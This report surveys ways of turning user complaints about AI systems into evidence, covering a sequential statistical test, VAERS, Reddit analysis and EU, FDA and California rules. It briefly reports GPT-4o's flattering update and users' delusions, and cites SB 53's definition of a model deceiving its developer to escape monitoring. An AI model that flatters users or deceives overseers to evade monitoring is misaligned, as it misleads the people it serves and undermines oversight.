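The CDC and FDA jointly run the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine seems to be the cause. Doctors and manufacturers must report certain events. If a problem turns up unusually often, the agencies investigate it with other data. They find that most reported events were unrelated to the vaccine.

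VAERS proved useful in 2021, after doctors had described individual cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) following COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later analysed the VAERS reports and found that the risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single case could have shown.

### What other channels miss

The AI Incident Database collects news about harm from any kind of AI. One entry is about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The incident is worth recording, but the entry describes what the police did, and a collection of such stories can't show how often any one system fails. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that when he founded the database, he hoped companies and governments would share their own records too. Most have not, and he thinks companies hold back partly because a written record of harm could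 help someone sue them.

Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, and other schemes for disclosing flaws collect reports about particular systems, but they usually treat each report as a separate fault to fix. The US consumer finance regulator similarly forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.

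Social media combines reports crudely, through likes and reposts that show other people recognise a problem. This worked for GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, which affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Around the same time, Reddit users described people who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but Dai and colleagues saw no comparably decisive response. A rollback, the remedy for the flattery, could not have solved this problem, so publicity does not fully explain the difference in response. Still, a fault that affects few people or takes a long time to explain is unlikely to go viral.

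### A score that changes with every report

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht, 2025) addresses how many similar reports make a pattern by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users. The organisation collecting reports doesn't want to react to small differences, so it will raise an alarm only if it has good evidence that the group's underlying share of reports is above 15%. It suspects that the share may be 30%. It can use a likelihood-ratio test, which keeps a score of how much better 30% explains the reports than 15% does. The score starts at 1 and changes with each report:

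- A report from the group doubles the score (0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2).
- A report from anyone else multiplies it by about 0.82 (0.70 ÷ 0.85).

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the true share is 30%, ten typical reports include three from the group and seven from other people, and together they roughly double the score (2³ × 0.82⁷ ≈ 2). The score starts at 1, so reaching 20 takes a little over four doublings, or about 42 reports on average.

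If the true share is only 15%, each new report multiplies the score by 1 on average (0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 1). The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. However long she plays, her chance of ever having £20 is at most one in 20, because a higher chance would mean that she gained money on average. The organisation can therefore check the score after every report, for years, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%. If an analyst instead repeated an ordinary significance test after every report, she would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

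To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% while testing ten groups at once, the organisation raises the alarm level for each group from 20 to 200. Because the score grows by multiplication, reaching the higher level takes only about 32 more reports, for a total of 74.

Small groups are harder to protect because the test needs more reports to detect a pattern. A group that made up 1% of users and sent 3% of reports would be as over-represented as the group in the example, but the test would need about 500 reports to detect that its share was above 1.5%.

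The example also depends on a good guess about the true share. If the true share were 20% instead of 30%, the score would tend to shrink, and the alarm might never sound. Dai and colleagues' preferred version avoids this by adjusting the multipliers after each report to fit the evidence so far. Even with the best multipliers, detecting a share of 20% would take about 330 reports.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

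Dai and colleagues ran their test on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, and looked for any group whose share of reports was more than twice its share of the vaccinated. They allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

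Those numbers are impressively small, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. The researchers suggest that the cases doctors had published by then would have been reason enough to look. The data were also unusually good, because CDC says it usually doesn't know how many people have received a vaccine, and that COVID-19 was an exception. Without that number, nobody can work out a group's share of the vaccinated. An AI company may know roughly who its users are, but an outside body often will not.

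The comparison also can't separate the effect of a vaccine from a risk a group already had. If young men already get myocarditis more often than other people, they will be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine is harmless. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate the vaccine rather than to withdraw it.

For mortgages, the researchers used 2019 applications to three large American lenders. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and they divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected reports, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about which rejected applicants were most likely to complain. The table gives averages over 100 runs for two alarm levels. "Harm" is the actual rate of such rejections in the first group flagged, relative to the average for all applicants.

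| Who complains most | Reports needed, alarm at 1.2 times expected share | Harm | Reports needed, alarm at 1.8 times | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

On average, the test found groups that lenders had treated worse, even when most complaints came from people with weak applications. With the higher alarm level, the test found more severe harm but needed 11 to 26 times as many reports. A faster, approximate version of the test was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had suffered only 5% more harm than average.

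### When one group complains more readily

A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm, or because its members are more willing to complain. VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, seems to have this problem. Asch, Luo and Chen (2024) analysed 620,456 reports in *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States*. They found that a 10% increase in a state's Republican vote was associated with 5% higher odds that someone would report a problem after vaccination, and 25% higher odds that they would report a severe one. Political attitudes to the vaccine are a more likely explanation than a difference in its effects.

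Dai and colleagues reply that the test is still informative if there is a limit to how much readiness varies. Let β be the number of times a group is over-represented in the reports, and b the most that its ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the ratio for everyone. Then

group's true risk ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ b

If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm they experience, then their risk of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

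In the earlier example, the alarm at 15% shows only that the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.5. If its members could be twice as willing to report harm as other people, the alarm is no evidence that they suffer more of it, since 1.5 ÷ 2 is less than 1. To allow for this, the organisation would have to set the alarm at 20%, and if the true share were 30%, it would need about 106 reports instead of 42. It can reuse its existing reports, because rerunning this kind of test at a higher threshold doesn't invalidate the result.

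Nobody can learn b from the reports alone. The researchers could calculate it in the mortgage simulations, where its highest value for any group was 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7, depending on who complained. When the aim was to find groups with at least 1.2 times the average risk, the strictest alarm they tried allowed for values of b only up to 1.5. So in two of the three simulations, the guarantee did not cover every group, although the groups the test flagged did have a higher risk on average.

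The reply also doesn't address groups that report harm less readily than others. If a group suffers twice the average harm but its members are half as likely to report it, its share of the reports looks normal. An organisation reassured by the lack of an alarm would overlook the people least likely to speak up. It could reduce this risk by asking a random sample from each group whether they had experienced the problem and whether they had reported it, much as a hospital could use a random survey to correct its thumbs ratings.

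### False and coordinated reports

The researchers also show how to estimate what fraction of a group has been harmed, but the estimate depends on how often people report harm that did not happen. Suppose unharmed members of a group report as often as the average user, and harmed members report twice as often. If the group as a whole reports 1.5 times as often as average, half of its members were harmed. But if unharmed members report 1.5 times as often as average, the group could have the same reporting rate without anyone having been harmed.

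The test assumes that reports are independent, but those in a campaign are not, so a small campaign of false reports could set off the alarm. In the example with an alarm level of 20, five false reports from the group would be enough if they arrived first, because the score would double each time and reach 32. After 100 honest reports, ten of them from the group, it would take 20 false ones.

Honest reports can distort the count. CDC says that when the media cover side effects, more people report whatever health problems they have after a vaccination. The commentary *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* notes that nobody validates VAERS reports when they come in, and cites research that treats them as a measure of public feeling about vaccines. Since May 2025 the public VAERS files have also included follow-up reports about a patient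 and dose already reported, and counting these as new cases would exaggerate the problem.

Dai and colleagues accept that people may try to game a reporting scheme, and suggest checking a subset of the reports. For a chatbot, the organisation collecting the reports could ask for a transcript and compare it with the company's logs. But this would favour people who kept a record, and an outside organisation would need the company's help to see the logs.

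A narrower scheme would also produce reports that are easier to act on. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that vague criteria can overwhelm a scheme with low-quality reports. They recommend starting mandatory company reporting with a few clearly defined, severe kinds of event and keeping reports of lesser harms voluntary. But a scheme that accepted only events on a list could miss the unexpected faults that Dai and colleagues most want to find.

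### Reddit posts as reports

People already describe their experiences with ChatGPT on Reddit. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote on the site's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to find recurring topics and a language model to label them. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

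To find out how early someone could have noticed, the researchers replayed the posts in order and used a sequential test to look for topics that had become at least 5% more common. The earliest alert for therapy would have come on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew.

That date relies on hindsight, because the researchers chose the therapy topic themselves, knowing that it would matter. The result also depended on how well the software had learned the topic, and the version it learned from the forum's first few months produced no alert. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time as those about therapy, and an analyst in 2024 might not have known how to interpret either.

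The alert also would not have shown that anyone was being harmed. Among posts about therapy but not attachment, 20% described ChatGPT's positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The alert would have been a good reason for OpenAI to study how GPT-4o affected people who relied on it for emotional support, but not a good reason to withdraw the model.

Posts can still show what matters to people, which usage figures can't. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about the change (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, although OpenAI had reported that companionship and emotional issues accounted for only 1.9% of messages. Dai and colleagues see the gap as some evidence of how strongly this use affects people. Selection bias must explain some of the gap, as with the #keep4o posts, and Reddit's users are disproportionately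 young, male, white and educated.

### When nobody has to act

The researchers now update their analysis of the forum every day on a public website, but nobody has promised to act when an alert appears. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no scheme in mainstream use that collects reports about an AI system, combines them and leads to action.

Two narrower projects by outsiders set out to measure something specific, which is easier than looking for unknown faults. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed its software as a result. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers,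 had a clearer effect. Drivers used its statistics to organise, and the findings influenced legislation.

Outside projects often run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised for a similar purpose, no longer exists. A company can afford to run a scheme for much longer, but it has less reason to publish an embarrassing result, especially if a court might later treat that result as proof that the company knew about the harm.

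Aviation has dealt with part of this problem by protecting the people who report. Gailmard and colleagues note that people who report to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System get some immunity from penalties, including suspension of a pilot's licence. An AI company could offer similar protection to its staff and clients. It could also publish its alarm level in advance and let an independent body run the test, so that outsiders would know when the test raised an alarm and could ask what the company had done in response.

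## Law on monitoring and changing AI systems after release

Some laws oblige companies to collect evidence about AI systems in use, report serious harm and repair faults, whereas companies can ignore the findings of a voluntary reporting scheme. The most detailed of these laws is the EU's AI Act, although its main rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US law on medical devices covers how a maker can keep retraining a product that a regulator has already authorised. Neither law specifies how many complaints, or what kind, should lead to a change.

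### Which systems the EU rules cover, and from when

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first group is systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, and it includes software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws, including many medical devices. ChatGPT, Cursor's coding agent and Facebook's ranking would not normally belong to either group. The European Commission quoted an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no obligations under the Act.

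The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

In practice, the duties to monitor systems and report incidents probably have little to apply to before December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed both the rule that decides which systems are high-risk and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor. The articles that set out the two duties are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that both duties already apply to some products, which is a fair literal reading.

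Systems already on sale when the main requirements begin are exempt until their provider makes a significant change to their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason not to fix faults that require a redesign. Suppose customers complain about a loan-scoring program released in 2026. If the provider redesigns it in 2028 to fix the fault, the whole Act applies to it. Small repairs don't end the exemption, though a provider may not be sure which repairs count as small.

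### Monitoring plans and incident reports

Article 72, in the amended text that the Commission keeps online, requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The provider is usually the company that developed the system. The data can come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation.

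The article doesn't mention complaints or ratings, or require a random sample. But a provider that just waited for complaints would hardly be collecting data "actively". Ratings alone would also be weak evidence of accuracy, as with the hospital assistant, which had ratings on only 1.6% of its interactions.

The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus removed its power to do so and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first group's requirements begin. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. But two companies selling similar loan software may then measure different things, which makes it harder for a regulator to see that one is worse.

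Article 73 deals with serious incidents. Article 3 defines these as faults that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than these limits:

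| Incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days |

The time for reporting may start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, though the Act says only that this happens "where applicable". If a bank learns of an incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 9 March, the provider's deadline might be 16 March or 24 March, depending on which date counts. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours must take on the reporting duties itself.

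After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that wants to roll back quickly should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs, which its engineers will also need.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. However, some harms are visible only across many cases. Suppose loan software wrongly rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of the rest. No single rejection would look like a serious incident. Among 40 creditworthy applicants from each group, there would be 12 wrongful rejections against 8, a gap of about one standard error, which could easily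 be chance. Among 400 from each, there would be 120 against 80, a gap of more than three standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance.

The Act doesn't specify when such a comparison shows that a breach is reasonably likely. A provider that never makes the comparison will have nothing to report, so incident reporting depends on the quality of the monitoring. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authority about a suspected breach, and the authority must take these complaints into account. This can help a little, but a rejected applicant can't see the other applicants' results.

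### Systems that learn from their own decisions

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

Retraining may not correct an error in loan software, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose the software gives everyone in a group a 12% risk of default, when the true figure is 6%, and the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. Nobody in the group gets a loan, so the bank never gets repayment data that would show the error, however often the provider retrains the software.

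The bank could break the feedback loop by lending to a random 200 of the people it would have rejected. If the software's predicted default rate of 12% were right, about 24 would default, but the bank would see about 12, or 6%. The margin of error on that 6% is about 3.3 percentage points either way, small enough to show that 12% is too high. The experiment costs money if the software is right, but no amount of feedback from existing borrowers could replace it.

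The rule covers systems that "continue to learn", which Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as adapting automatically. A company whose engineers retrain a model by hand every three months might argue that the rule doesn't apply, even though its model learns from the same one-sided data. It would still have to keep the system accurate throughout its life. Article 15 also requires the provider to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric was used, so a company that adopts a new metric because of feedback would have to tell its customers.

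### When a change needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

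Retraining loan software on last year's repayments, by a method described in the original documents, would not make it a new system. Using the same software to screen tenants would, because that is a new purpose. Cases between these two are unclear. The preamble says that a change which "may affect" compliance makes the system new, whereas the definition requires that compliance "is affected". The definition is binding, but a provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance without repeating much of the assessment.

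A customer that alters a system may also legally become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The think tank CERRE wants clearer conditions for when this happens, as it argues in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission has been preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a site where Europe's parliaments share information.

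For most systems in the sensitive areas, including loan software, the provider carries out any new assessment itself. For a medical device, an independent body usually has to be involved, which makes a new assessment far more burdensome and gives the provider much more reason to plan its changes in advance.

### Approving changes before anyone needs them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for authorising changes in advance. The maker of a medical device normally needs fresh authorisation for each significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version dates from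 August 2025.

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what the agency recommends that a plan contain:

- The changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from new types of scanner.
- The method for developing, testing and releasing them, including which data the maker will use and what result the new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

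The maker can release a new version without another application if it passes the tests in the plan, but can't lower the pass mark to release a version that fails. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also sets out when a change needs a new application.

### Complaints from one hospital

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The program found 92% of cases in tests before release. Forty hospitals use it, and in three months one of them sends 12 complaints about missed cases while the others send almost none.

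The FDA's general rules for device makers already require the company to evaluate these complaints and to investigate any possible failure, or record why it did not. The company must also report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again, usually within 30 days. But the 12 complaints don't show how often the program fails, because this hospital may have more careful radiologists.

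The company therefore asks for every X-ray from those three months on which doctors eventually confirmed a collapsed lung, including the ones that nobody complained about:

| X-ray machine | Confirmed cases | Found by the program | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fixed machine | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| New portable machine | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| Both | 100 | 78 | 78% |

The program works as well as before on images from the old machine, so the problem is how it handles images from the new one. The true shares may be somewhat lower, because the table leaves out cases that both the program and the doctors missed.

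The company's plan allows retraining on images from new machines if two radiologists label each image. The retrained program must find at least 90% of cases on those machines, even at the lower end of the margin of error, and do no worse on the older ones. The company collects portable X-rays from several hospitals and keeps 300 confirmed cases out of training to use as a test. The new version finds 279 of them, or 93%, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so it passes the test with a lower end of 90.1%.

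With only 100 test cases, a score of 93% would have had a margin of error of 5 points, so it would have failed. The hospital that complained had only 40 confirmed cases from its portable machine, which were enough to reveal the fault but far too few to prove that the repair worked.

Suppose instead that the misses were on X-rays of children, because the hospital had begun using the program in its children's ward. The plan covers only adults, so retraining the program for children would change its intended use and require a new application. The company would first have to gather the evidence. The FDA then aims to decide the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. In the meantime, the company can tell every hospital not to use the program on children. Such a warning is often the fastest response to a complaint, and a company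 can issue one without having a plan.

The company found the fault only because one hospital complained. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how makers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which metrics and data to use, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. The agency said it was not proposing new requirements. Monitoring is difficult partly because it needs the correct diagnosis as well as the program's answer. If doctors follow up only the X-rays that the program flags, the hospital will learn about false alarms but not about missed cases.

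### Reports to California, and advice from NIST

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give both developers and the public a way to report a "critical safety incident". The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

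The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone whose partner developed delusions while talking to a chatbot would probably have no qualifying incident to report. Members of the public are also unlikely to notice most qualifying incidents, since many would happen inside a company. The reporting channel may be more useful to outside researchers and contractors.

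From 2027, SB 53 requires the office to publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports. The US vaccine system looks for patterns in ordinary complaints, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to do this. It also doesn't require a developer to change its model after a report.

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that users and affected communities have a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and that organisations build this feedback into the metrics they use to evaluate a system. This is closer to a duty to listen to the public than anything in Article 72, but it is voluntary. The framework also doesn't specify how to turn complaints into a metric, and three years later Rao and colleagues' survey for NIST still found few agreed methods of monitoring.

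### What the rules require of feedback

| Rule | Collection | Analysis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 72 | Data on performance in use | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | Correction if it does not, under Article 20 |
| EU Article 73 | Serious incidents | Investigation and risk assessment | Report and corrective action |
| EU Article 15 | None specified | None specified | Measures against feedback loops |
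| FDA complaint rules | Complaints the maker receives | Evaluation, and investigation of possible failures | Reports of serious cases |
| FDA change plan (optional) | Data named in the plan | Tests named in the plan | None, but changes that pass need no new application |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Yearly summary by the state | Report only |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Reports from users and affected people | Use in evaluation metrics | Recommended responses |

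Companies have to act mainly when a system breaks a legal requirement or causes serious harm. If users say a lawful system is tiresome or wastes their time, the provider can record this and do nothing more.

The rules also require much better evidence for changing a system than for investigating it. One death or one complaint can start an investigation, but a retrained diagnostic program has to pass a test before its release. This is sensible because investigating a false complaint wastes some staff time, whereas a bad update can harm patients in every hospital that installs it. The rules are weakest between these two stages, since none of them specifies how a company should estimate how common a fault is. A provider could therefore analyse a large but badly biased set of ratings and believe it had met its obligations.

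### How much to fix in advance

The main argument for a fixed change plan is that it makes updates predictable. The maker knows what it may change and can prepare the data, while hospitals know which changes to expect. A plan also stops the maker from choosing a test after seeing the results. If a company could declare success when any one of ten independent measures improved, and each had a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, a useless update would have about a 40% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

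The plan has to limit repeated attempts for the same reason. A company that retrained its model every five hours, as Cursor has done, and tested each version on the same 300 X-rays would eventually pass by chance. It would need a stricter pass mark or fresh test cases, but confirmed cases of a collapsed lung don't come in fast enough to supply a new test every five hours.

Critics of fixed plans can point out that feedback is most valuable when it reveals something nobody foresaw, which is also when a plan is least likely to help. In the children's ward, the company would understand the fault within days but might need many months to get a repair authorised. That delay could also discourage it from looking for faults outside the plan. The plan's tests can also become outdated. If they measure only how many collapsed lungs the program finds, a new version could pass despite being worse at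 something doctors have since come to rely on.

If makers responded by writing very broad plans, the FDA would be approving changes it couldn't properly assess. It would be better to keep permission to retrain narrow and plan separately for surprises. The maker could say in advance who will review unexpected complaints, how soon it will warn other hospitals, and when it will switch off a function or restore the previous version. In the case of the portable X-ray machine, the program had not changed, so restoring the previous version would not have helped. Switching the program off for that machine's images would have protected patients while the company prepared the repair.
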